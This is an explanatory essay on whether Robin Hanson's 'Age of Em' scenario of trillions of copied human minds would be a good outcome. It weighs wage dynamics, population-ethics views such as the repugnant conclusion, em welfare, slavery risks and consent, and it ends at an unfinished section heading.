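# Is Robin Hanson's Age of Em a good outcome?

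## The em world and Hanson's verdict on it

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, describes a future in which copies of human minds, running as software, do almost all of the world's work. Hanson calls these minds ems, short for brain emulations. In his scenario there are trillions of them. They work for most of their waking hours, most earn little more than it costs to run them, and many end after an hour or a day. They also never go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their free time in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. Near the end of the book, Hanson asks whether such a world would be good.

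The question is hard because ems do badly by some of the usual measures of a good society and well by others. They are about as poor as workers can be, yet they live in more bodily comfort than most people alive today. There are also trillions of them, so if we judge the outcome by adding up lives, a small error about whether the typical em's life is good could make us mistake an enormous loss for an enormous gain, or the reverse.

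### What an em is

Making an em requires a scan of one person's brain, detailed enough to record its cells and their connections, and a computer fast enough to run a model of them. Hanson defines the result as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in that brain, so it has the same mental habits as the person. He had worked out the idea two decades earlier in "If Uploads Come First", an article in the magazine Extropy (1994), where he called ems "uploads" and compared making one to porting a program. A programmer who knows the language an old program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works. Engineers would likewise need a good model of each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, and a map of how the units connect, but not a theory of how the whole produces thought.

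An em differs from a program that has only learned to talk like someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. A true emulation would contain the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

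Nobody in the scenario understands the brain as a whole, so nobody can redesign it. Engineers can only make small changes to a mind, comparable to the effect of a drug. Ems therefore remain recognisably human, which is why Hanson thinks ordinary economics and psychology can describe them.

Nobody is close to making a human em. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any organism's brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation a few decades away. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, but AI has advanced first, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that human emulation is unlikely to precede artificial general intelligence. The question is therefore whether something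 like the em world would be good if it came about.

Hanson has resisted that conclusion about timing. In the book he gave at least a 5 percent chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future, and in a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised the figure to 80 percent. He reasoned that other software would improve gradually, through many small innovations, and so would leave plenty of tasks for ems whenever they came.

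### How copying drives wages down

Human workers take decades to raise and train, but an em can make a copy of itself that is ready to work at once. In the Extropy article, Hanson considers an em who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy will have to start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she judged that the copy would find its life worth living, meaning better to have existed than not. Since the copy could practise contract law, that depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living.

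Now suppose that nobody offers to pay. If wages stand well above the lawyer's minimum, the copy can begin life in debt. A lender buys the hardware, the copy repays the loan out of its wages, and it still finds life worth living. Write *w* for the wage, *r* for the loan repayments and *m* for the lowest income, after repayments, at which she thinks a copy's life worth having. Leaving aside any savings she gives the copy, she will go on making copies as long as

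*w* − *r* ≥ *m*.

Each copy is another contract lawyer looking for work, so each pushes *w* down slightly. The copies think as she does and face the same choice, so copying continues until the wage falls to *m* + *r*.

Other lawyers will require higher wages, and many may dislike copying. But a few willing lawyers can supply as many copies as the market will take, so the others' reluctance does not keep wages up. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing lawyers that they cannot conspire to keep their price high. The wage then falls to near the lowest that any one capable em will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though there are now more lawyers, a large share of them copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades where no em has experience, as copies borrow money to train for them.

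Wages could stop falling at either of two floors. The first is set by ems' values, and is reached when almost no capable em thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, the lowest income on which an em can keep running and working. Below it, a further cut in living standards would reduce the em's productivity so much that it could not afford even the reduced standard. Hanson conceded in 1994 that few of the people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence wages today, so the first floor would hold if values stayed the same, but he expected them to change. Each round of copying would favour capable people who will work for little and "who value life even when life is hard", and lenders looking for safe borrowers would seek out the same people. Copies of the few original humans with the most extreme values would soon make up most of the population.

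He stopped short of predicting the greatest possible poverty. Lineages that copied themselves just for the pleasure of being numerous would eventually lose out to those that invested well, and leisure that makes a worker more productive would survive. Spending that does not pay for itself, which he calls "frills", would disappear.

Economists call an economy Malthusian when population grows until income falls to near subsistence. Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798. Hanson points out that most humans before industry lived near subsistence, as have nearly all animals. Wages have risen in recent centuries because wealth has grown faster than population. Ems would bring wages back down to near subsistence, because their numbers can grow as fast as factories can make hardware.

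The reasoning is simple and hard to fault on its own terms, but it assumes that lenders can enforce their loans, em labour stays in demand, and no government limits copying. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could stop the process, but doubts that anyone could manage the surveillance this would require.

### Work, speed and comfort

In the book, Hanson expects that once competing ems have been copied from 1,000 humans and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. An em at the top of that range could cover those costs with a quarter of its pay.

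All the ems copied from one original human form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Their 1,000 originals would be about one in eight million of today's population, and Hanson compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Ems in these clans tend to be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each day as they experience it.

Spurs do much of this work. A spur is a copy made for a short task, often a subjective hour long, after which it ends or retires. Because a spur starts fresh and then stops, it needs no evenings, weekends or old age, and Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. However, the original learns nothing from the task. He expects ems to regard the end of a spur as less than death, as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. In 1994 he compared it to drinking too much at a party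 and forgetting what happened.

Ems can also run at different speeds. The typical one is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed. Hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so a subjective hour costs about the same at any pace. Hanson has the em economy doubling in less than a month and the whole era lasting a year or two, but these periods feel much longer to a kilo-em. A calendar month is about 83 subjective years to it, so if the economy doubled once a month, a kilo-em would see growth of less than 1 percent per subjective year, which is slower than most economies today. An era of two calendar years would last 2,000 subjective years. That is several times longer than a kilo-em's career, because after a few subjective centuries its mind grows too inflexible to compete and it has to retire.

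These two figures deserve less confidence than the wage argument. Hanson estimates the length of the era by extending a pattern from the three earlier eras of foraging, farming and industry, and three cases are weak evidence for a trend. The doubling time is also supported by how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new goods.

Ems are poor in the sense that they have little time of their own and would soon cease to run without their wages. Unlike poor humans, though, Hanson writes that they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death. Most work in virtual offices, and they spend their leisure in virtual worlds that prevent direct violence and let everyone be beautiful.

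### The two standards in "Choices"

In the chapter *Choices*, Hanson turns from describing the em world to judging it. He first sets aside two kinds of reader. Some care little about anything beyond the near future, and to them the em era is "a big zero" however it goes. Others care mainly about the very distant future, so the era matters to them only through its effect on later ages, a topic Hanson places beyond the book's scope. The second exclusion is a large one, since he wrote in a later blog post, *Baum on Age of Em*, that humans should probably worry more about how short the era is, and about not knowing what comes next, than about losing their wealth to ems.

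Hanson first judges the em era by the standard people seem to use when they talk about distant futures. His evidence is *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), which reports eight studies with 595 participants. Participants imagined the society of 2050 after a particular change, such as looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for some religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in its crime, poverty and technology, in its values, and in the character of its people. Of these expected differences, only benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was consistently associated with support for the change today. Expecting less crime, poverty and disease was also associated with somewhat more support, but the overall effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for benevolence.

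Hanson explains the finding by saying that people think abstractly about remote things. In his view, abstract talk about morals serves partly to impress others, so people praise futures whose residents follow accepted norms. He does not admire this standard. In an earlier post on the same research, *What About The Future Matters?*, he called the result "pretty sad" because future people will care about many things besides their own benevolence. He also criticized the statistics and the narrow choice of scenarios. His use of the research goes beyond what it tested. Bain and colleagues measured which features of an imagined society of ordinary humans, a few decades away, went with support for political changes now. Their participants did not judge a world of copied minds.

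Hanson concludes that the em world does well on warmth and morality. His account of em personalities partly supports this. Competition favours originals who are agreeable, conscientious and not neurotic. Most ems are near the age at which productivity peaks, a subjective 50 or more, and he expects older minds to lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust more. But he also expects the large clans to discriminate against the rare ones, workers to flatter their bosses more, and em culture to value sharing less than ours does. A deeper difficulty is that the verdict depends on whose norms count. Hanson says that ems reject many values his readers hold dear, and a reader who thinks that ending a spur is killing someone will not call ems moral just because they are honest and friendly at work.

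The second standard is utilitarian, based on the welfare in a world. Hanson measures this by counting how many creatures find their lives worth living. He says the em world does well by this standard too, and adds that productive people tend to be happier. The count is certainly large, since a trillion ems at the typical speed would live a quadrillion subjective years in one calendar year, compared with about eight billion for all of humanity today.

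A count of this kind gives a barely tolerable life the same weight as an excellent one, so it doesn't show which sort ems have. The favourable grade depends on ems being right that their lives are good, which is a matter of psychology. It also depends on great numbers making up for low incomes, and that leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. The count largely leaves out the humans who live through the change. In Hanson's account, they get rich quickly and stop being the centre of attention.

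### Whether the book takes a side

*The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017), the first academic review of the book, treated all this as advocacy. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, praised the book as by far the most detailed description of an em world, but called it "pro-em" and its argument unpersuasive. He thought the prospects for humans were so bad that one had to ask whether anyone should create ems at all, and he found no detailed treatment of that question. He did find a proposal to subsidise the technologies "to speed the arrival of this transition", along with subsidies to make it smoother and more equal. He judged this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

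Hanson answered in *Baum on Age of Em* that he had "tried not to take much of a position" on the overall value of the em world, and that a section near the end of the book reviewed many ways of evaluating it neutrally. He added that readers will always look for a position in a book like his and then complain that he has not defended it well enough.

Someone who dreaded the em world but thought it inevitable could still accept some of Hanson's policy advice and the reasoning behind it. Emulation needs fast computers, good scans and good models of brain cells, and any of the three could be ready last. If the cell models come last, Hanson expects a transition that few people see coming, so he recommends speeding up research on them. In the Extropy article he had argued that delay also makes matters worse because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, which lets the first ems multiply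 faster and take a larger lead over everyone else. A ban in one country would just move the work to another.

Baum has the stronger argument here. Paying for the em world to arrive earlier assumes that it is not worth preventing, which someone who thought it avoidable could not take for granted. A neutral review of standards cannot justify that assumption. Hanson's review is also less neutral in its results than his reply suggests, since he reports that the em world does well by both the everyday and utilitarian standards. But Baum goes too far in treating the book as an argument for ems. In its last pages, Hanson accepts that many features of the em era may repel his readers, and asks only that they try hard to see it as its residents would before disowning their descendants.

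## Many poor lives or fewer rich ones: the repugnant conclusion

In an online exchange, a reader asked Hanson to compare the em world with life now. He replied that if ems arrive as he expects, they will add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that the quality of those lives will be similar. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. A critic in the same exchange said he would rather the animals and humans of the past had lived better lives than that more of them had lived. The two disagree about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

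### Parfit's world Z and the em world

The best-known problem in population ethics is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his original wording. The conclusion is that for any population A of ten billion or more people who all live very well, some far larger population Z would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in Z has a life only just worth living. The total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare, implies this conclusion.

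The em world resembles Z in its very large population and in the pressure that keeps everyone near a minimum, but the minimum may be of a different kind. If wages stop falling at the lowest level some capable em will accept for a copy, the copy earns just enough for its maker to consider its life barely worth living, and the result is very close to Z.

If wages stop at subsistence instead, ems would have accepted even lower wages, so they must think that life at subsistence is more than barely worth living. Subsistence depends on the price of hardware, energy and cooling, while the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, depends on what the life is like. An em on a subsistence income could be well above the neutral level because its surroundings are pleasant, or below it because its work is miserable. The em world could therefore be much better than Z,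 or worse.

Hanson's comparison also differs from Parfit's in that the humans exist in both of his cases and the ems are extra, so nobody has to give up A for Z. Philosophers call this mere addition. Many people who dislike Z find it harmless, but it is also the first step of an argument that ends in Z. Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* gives a version with numbers. In the first world, 5 billion people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. In the second, those people rate 8.1 and there are 5 billion more at 7. In the third, all 10 billion rate 8. The second world seems better than the first, and the third seems better than the second, because the worse-off half gains much more than the other half loses. The third must then be better than the first, although the only difference is that it has twice as many people. Repeating these steps, with welfare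 slightly lower each time, eventually leads to Z. Someone who accepts Hanson's addition but rejects Z has to say which later step fails.

### What the rival views conclude

Suppose we have to choose between 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each and 10 trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey, gives a formula for each of the main views, where *N* is the number of individuals and *Q* is their average welfare.

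| View | Value of a population | 10 billion at 100 | 10 trillion at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *N* × *Q* | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Average | *Q* | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level of 2 | *N* × (*Q* − 2) | 0.98 trillion | −10 trillion |

The em world is ten times as good as the human world on the total view, but worse on the average view. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. With a threshold of 2, each em makes the world slightly worse, even though its life is worth living.

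Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling, so each extra life counts for less. With an average welfare of 1, the ems can score no more than the ceiling. The humans, with an average of 100, score higher unless the first 10 billion lives bring the function to less than a hundredth of its ceiling.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each em has a welfare of 1. If ems are at 50, their total is 500 trillion on the total view and 480 trillion on the critical-level view, and only the average view still clearly ranks the humans higher. If Hanson is right that ems live about as well as humans, even the average view gives almost no reason to prefer the humans. Much of the disagreement about the em world is therefore about how ems would feel.

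Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) defends the average view with the case of a family deciding whether to have another child. It argues that the child would count equally with everyone else if born but doesn't count if never born, so the smaller family is the right choice if everyone in it would be better off. This is persuasive when the new child would make the others worse off. It doesn't apply to Hanson's case, where adding ems makes nobody worse off, yet the average view still condemns adding them if they are a little less happy than humans.

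The average view can also favour Z. Zuber and colleagues point out that the repugnant result can arise when we add new lives to a group whose welfare doesn't change, such as everyone who has already died, and that even the average view then implies it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billion people lived before us at an average welfare of −10. Adding 10 billion lives at 100 raises the average for all of history to 0. Adding 10 trillion at 1 raises it to about 0.9, so the average view prefers the ems. A critic who thinks that most lives in history were bad, as Hanson suspected of the critic he was answering, can't rely on averages to rule out the em world.

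Critical-level views have a different defect. With a threshold of 2, creating 10 trillion ems at a welfare of 1 is as bad as creating 100 billion people at −98, which is a life of torment. Creating 90 billion of the tormented people would therefore be better than creating the 10 trillion ems, who are glad to exist. One repair replaces the threshold with a range, so that adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. If ems' lives fell within it, their world would be incomparable with the human one, which is a weaker verdict than the condemnation critics want.

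According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Proponents often add that existing can't be better for a person than never having existed. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, we are "neutral about making happy people". If both claims are right, the ems' good lives give no reason to create them, and whether the Age of Em is a good outcome depends on how the humans who live through the change fare.

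Most people think it matters to prevent lives of great suffering. Karnofsky points out that if bad lives count against a future and good lives count for nothing, any large population makes the future worse, because some of its members will be miserable. If one in a thousand of 10 trillion ems had a bad life, there would be 10 billion bad lives and nothing to offset them. The same reasoning makes human extinction look desirable. But the total view implies that a quintillion people in torment, along with enough mediocre lives, would be better than a quintillion flourishing people. Karnofsky ends up sympathizing with both sides of his argument.

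Some philosophers now accept the repugnant conclusion, since every view has strange results somewhere. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), argued that the conclusion is true and that the case against it rests only on intuition. Parfit wrote in 2017 that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions were implausible. The 29 signatories of the 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues agreed only that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and they had different reasons. Some think our intuitions fail with very large numbers, or that we picture ourselves among the population and so favour the better-off one, or that we mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. The last mistake is easy to make about ems, since the word "subsistence" brings hunger to mind. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear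 enough meaning for the conclusion to be well defined. That doubt would also undermine Hanson's utilitarian standard, which counts such lives.

The statement mostly collects existing arguments, and the number of signatures shouldn't persuade anyone who finds Z plainly worse. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further, arguing from formal proofs that no plausible theory avoids the conclusion in all its forms. They also argue that these puzzles matter little for policy because population changes slowly. Even if birth and death rates moved to replacement levels immediately, the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion. But the choice between theories would matter a great deal for ems, because a decision to allow or forbid copying could change the population a thousandfold within a year or so.

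### How poor should ems be?

Even someone who accepts the total view need not want ems to be as numerous as possible. A toy model shows why. Suppose a fixed flow of resources *R* supports ems at an income of *c* each, and *u*(*c*) is the welfare of an em with that income. There are *R*/*c* ems, so total welfare is

*W* = (*R*/*c*) × *u*(*c*).

Cutting every income by 1 percent makes room for about 1 percent more ems, which adds 1 percent of *u*(*c*) for each existing em. It also costs each of them 1 percent of *c* times *u*′(*c*), the welfare that a little more income would bring. The total peaks where the gain and the loss are equal:

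*u*(*c*) = *c* *u*′(*c*).

If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare is zero at the neutral income *n*, then *u* = ln(*c*/*n*) and total welfare is highest at an income of about 2.72*n*. In units of *R*/*n*, total welfare is 0.37 at that income and still 0.35 at 4*n*, with about a third fewer ems. At 1.1*n* it is only 0.09, and below *n* it is negative, so each extra em lowers it further. If competition pushed incomes almost to the neutral level, an em world would produce less than a quarter of the welfare its resources could support. On these assumptions, a utilitarian has good reason to limit copying.

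Hanson's strongest argument is that this curve is wrong for ems. Beautiful virtual surroundings cost very little compared with the hardware that runs an em's mind, so extra income may do little for an em who can already afford to keep running. If welfare is positive and hardly rises with income, total welfare is highest when there are as many ems as possible, so the best income is subsistence. Subsistence is also the best income on the logarithmic curve if the neutral income is less than about 37 percent of subsistence.

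Shulman and Bostrom (2020) support part of this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect digital minds to need much less income than humans for the same standard of living, since virtual goods are cheap and digital minds need not suffer from disease, pollution or bodily ageing. They argue that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful case for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. But the low cost of comfort doesn't show that a life made up mostly of work is good, and the result depends on where the neutral level lies.

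The model also treats resources as fixed, although ems are workers who build factories and hardware. An extra em who produces as much as it consumes takes nothing from the others, so on the total view adding it is an improvement whenever its life is above the neutral level. In an economy that doubles every month, the best course on that view could be to copy rapidly early on and raise incomes later, when growth slows. But competition would tend to keep incomes low even then, because nobody would be in charge of stopping the copying. The model leaves out unequal incomes too, and any effect of income on how well ems work.

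### Counting years and copies

A total also depends on whether we count subjective time or clock time. In one calendar year, a trillion typical ems live a quadrillion subjective years, but only a trillion years by the clock. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. Andreas Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), at least about pleasures and pains.

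Mogensen asks what it could mean for a pain to feel longer than it lasts by the clock. People report that time seemed to slow during car crashes and earthquakes, and one theory is that their thoughts sped up relative to outside events. But he argues that a pain of a given strength is no worse just because more thoughts accompany it. He doesn't conclude that clock time is the right measure, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt duration matters in itself.

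His argument is weaker for the other things that make a life go well. An em who has written ten books and kept a friendship for decades has done so even if only a few calendar weeks have passed. Whether pleasure and pain should be measured in subjective time or clock time remains open, and the answer affects how an em economy should use its hardware. Since cost rises in proportion to speed, the hardware for one em at 1,000 times human speed could run 1,000 ems at human speed. Both options contain the same amount of life in subjective time, but the slow ems have 1,000 times as much in clock time. If clock time is the right measure, running ems at their typical speed would be an enormous waste.

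It is also unclear whether copies of one person count separately. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to it. It would also mean that nobody could cause new pain or pleasure in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere.

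Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two, and imagines splitting a computer that runs a mind by slicing every wire lengthwise. In his view, a second experience begins once insulation separates the halves, because each could then respond independently to different inputs. If engineers only duplicate the basic components and rejoin their outputs at each step, there is still only one experience. An em running on hardware with this kind of backup would therefore not count twice.

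Few ems would be exact duplicates for long, because copies diverge as soon as they do different work. On Bostrom's argument their experiences add up, which is enough for the total view. Other views also depend on the number of persons, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an almost exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. This matters most for spurs, which might work for an hour and then end. If such a spur is a person, its lifetime welfare is tiny, so it would lower the average, and on a critical-level view it would count against the world however pleasant the hour was. If the hour is instead part of the longer life of the em the spur came from, it can count in the world's favour.

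### Good compared with what?

Hanson's verdict depends on comparing the em world with one that has no ems, whereas his critics compare it with a world of fewer, richer minds. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, considers whether happy regions of the universe should create ten times as many people with one-tenth the quality of life. Doing so would raise the share of people who are at least fairly happy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. On the face of it, he says no, but he adds that the answer depends on how unhappy the remaining people are.

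Yudkowsky's main argument for preferring fewer, better lives is that if the universe is large enough for every possible person to exist somewhere, creating more people here gives existence to nobody who would otherwise lack it. It only changes what sort of place they are born into, so we should care more about quality. Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this makes sense, and readers objected that if everyone exists anyway, it's hard to see how any action matters. Bostrom also starts from a universe this large, but concludes that we can still add to the experience in it. Yudkowsky's preference may be right, but this argument gives it little support.

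Whether the richer world is possible is a separate question. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, also on LessWrong, the programmer Wei Dai listed six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence. A world government could control population, or strong defences could let each nation limit its numbers without fear of invasion. Nations that spent too much on people and too little on machines might fall behind those with fewer people. Growth might have no limit, ideas might divert people from having children, or wars and other disasters might keep numbers down.

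Hanson replied that his prediction is mostly about median income, and that strong defences might enrich nations that limit their populations without raising the world median. His reply is stronger for ems, because if even one territory allowed free copying, most ems would soon live there and the typical em would be poor, however well the others lived. Disasters would not raise incomes for long either, since ems could replace their losses in weeks. World government is the most promising item on the list for ems. Dai's objection to the median still has some force, because a few very rich owners could preserve much that the typical em could not afford, though they would do little for the welfare of the trillions of poor ems.

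Ems could also exist in a society very different from Hanson's. Another essay by Karnofsky, *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* on Cold Takes, draws much of its inspiration from *The Age of Em*, but he expects a real world of digital people to have little in common with it. One of his suggestions is that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly and cheaply. Since a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, running slowly would postpone most of the cost of that life but wouldn't reduce it unless hardware became cheaper in the meantime. Still, a society could choose to pay for these retirements, which would give the copies something to look forward to.

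Hanson responds to such alternatives by saying that people overrate their influence. In the exchange about life now, he said that we can't choose between outcomes as different as ems, other advanced AI and neither, and that at most we might bring about an em world a little sooner or make the transition more stable. He also told his critics that his analysis could help them find policies to push the future in the direction they favoured. When a reader asked how both could be true, he said that even a small influence is worth using well. These claims are consistent, but they are about what we should do, and being unavoidable doesn't make an outcome good.

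Hanson has a better reason to distrust the richer world. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he worries less about the quality of the life that may one day fill the universe than about whether life will fill it at all. Rich societies turn to what he calls higher needs, and may settle into a comfortable stability and stop growing. If so, limiting copies to keep ems rich could prevent far more lives than it improved. His evidence is that growth in rich nations has slowed recently, which is thin support for a claim about all of the future. His own arithmetic also allows for wealth. He estimates that humanity has grown by a factor of ten million so far, and thinks that filling the universe would take between three and ten more such leaps. Three would be enough to give one star in a thousand as many people as Earth has now, all of them rich.

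## Would an em's life be good?

On the total view, trillions of ems would improve the world only if the typical em's life contained more good than bad. Ems don't exist yet, so all the evidence about how their lives would go is indirect.

### Comfort and slavery

Hanson first argues that even a poor em would have comforts. He adds in *The Age of Em* that most em jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and that low status would hurt less than it does now because nearly everyone an em knows would be just as poor. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a book by Bostrom, he wrote that a low wage "is just not like being a slave".

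Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, asked in his review of the book why ems' owners wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death. Software that spares an em these things can also inflict them. Hanson argues in the book that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests it does little to motivate skilled workers. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because their workers would quit, which slaves can't do. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed, and they built a bomb quickly.

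Caplan also thinks ems would be easier to terrorise than the slaves of the past. An owner who doesn't know what a slave can do has to guess at a quota. Caplan says in a rejoinder to Hanson that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. An em's owner wouldn't have to guess, because he could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then hold every other copy to what they achieved (Caplan 2016). The law would not intervene, because most people would not see ems as human. Caplan calls this a great outcome, since he doubts that ems would be conscious. Anyone who accepts his economics but thinks ems can feel should be horrified.

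In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replied that masters have controlled slaves to very different degrees. They relied on pain to make slaves row galleys, dig silver and pick cotton. Where the work needed judgement or goodwill, or was easy to sabotage, they rarely used pain and often let slaves keep some of their earnings. He argued that most em jobs would be complex, and that in those jobs a lender owed part of an em's wages would do about as well as an owner. An em that became poor could also stay free by running more slowly.

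The first ems would have some protection too. Early scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned either expect decent treatment or are killed against their will, as Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status*. He assumes that they are successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. Human owners would also find ems hard to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checks on ordinary ems once a day leaves them alone for what they experience as three or four years. Em managers would have to supervise them instead, and McCluskey expects those managers to feel for their workers as human managers do.

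Hanson's history is weaker than his economics. He says slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) objected that some statements in the review are wrong. Hanson concedes that monitoring would get easier, that attitudes to slavery might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive em could fill a whole slave sector. In the Extropy article, he had warned that pirates might steal a single copy and torture millions more copies into working in hidden places.

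Hanson is probably right about the typical em, and Caplan's own prediction of docile workers supports him. Caplan wrote that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources torturing and scaring them. But even rare slavery would matter in a population this large. If 1 percent of ems were tortured slaves, total welfare would stay positive only if a tortured life were less than 99 times as bad as an ordinary em's life is good.

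### What poor people report

Hanson reminds readers frightened by subsistence wages that such wages have been common in history and that a billion people still live on them. Caplan imagines saying this to middle-class parents whose child will grow up equally poor, and thinks it would make them feel worse. Hanson replied that a fact can be worth remembering even if it is no reason not to worry. Caplan is right that a fate can be both common and bad. The history is reassuring only if most of those poor lives were good, and surveys of poor people give some evidence on whether they were.

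The most favourable survey is *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024). It is based on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, in rural communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 percent of households had received any cash during the study, and at most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 per person a year. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 on average. Four sites averaged above 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

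In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with an income below $4,500 per head averaged more than 5.5. Part of the gap comes from wording. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, and in the same countries this produces answers 0.3 to 1 point lower than a question about satisfaction. Even so, many of the communities reported far higher satisfaction than their incomes would predict. Household wealth explained only about 5 percent of the variation between individuals, while a model that also included their village explained 35 percent.

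Other evidence is less encouraging. For *Happy just because* (2021), Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues repeatedly interviewed 474 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. The most common answer in each society was that life was "good", but average satisfaction was only slightly above neutral. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses survey data to argue that people living in poverty do not romanticize it as some outsiders do.

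The surveys show that people can be satisfied with very little money, but are a poor guide to ems. These families produce much of what they need themselves, so their cash income understates how well they live. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that family, trust and contact with nature may account for the high scores, and an em that works most of its waking hours might have less of all three. But health was the most prominent reason the Tsimane', Baka and Punan gave for how satisfied they were, and ems don't fall ill.

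Nobody knows which score on the scale corresponds to the neutral level, so an average of 6.8 doesn't prove that most of these lives are worth living. The surveys also covered only living adults, which leaves out the many children in past centuries who died young. This matters less for ems, who start as adults.

### Does agreeing to be copied show that life is good?

Hanson argues from consent that most ems would be glad to exist, because ems choose to be copied and copying favours those who value life even when it is hard.

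Stuart Armstrong, who prefers better lives to more lives, objected that selection favours minds that want to keep living, whether or not they are happy. People can want to live without faring well, because they have reasons to go on living other than enjoying it. In the same exchange, a translator who loved their husband and cat and dreaded dying said they would respond to a proposal to create another person with the same life by asking why on earth anyone would want to.

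A toy model shows what competition could do with this gap. Let *h* be the welfare a copy can expect over its life, and let *a* be the strength of its attachment to existing, whether from fear, duty or instinct. Suppose that the em agrees to be copied whenever

*h* + *a* ≥ 0.

An em with *a* = 0 refuses any life that would be bad for it. One with *a* = 5 accepts lives as bad as *h* = −5, so it will work for less. If wages fall to the lowest level that any capable em will accept, the most attached em outcompetes the others and its copies live at *h* = −*a*. They would all sincerely want to live, even though their lives would be bad. If wages stop at subsistence before they fall that far, *h* might still be positive, but we couldn't infer that from the ems' willingness to live.

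A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out another weakness of consent. One em agrees and its copies do the work, so an egoist who doesn't identify with its copies might agree even with almost no assurances about what happens to them.

Hanson replied that Armstrong must think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. Armstrong must then see himself as a rare exception, and may wonder whether his existence justifies the suffering that produced it. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but it doesn't restore the argument from consent. Evolution also selected our ancestors for clinging to life, so their wish to go on living is as doubtful a guide to their welfare as an em's would be.

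Armstrong's objection also has limits, because it removes a reason to think ems are happy but gives no reason to think they are miserable. How selection would affect their happiness depends largely on whether happy minds work better. Hanson thinks they do, while the reading group's summary of Bostrom's book treats the question as open.

### Is ending a spur a death?

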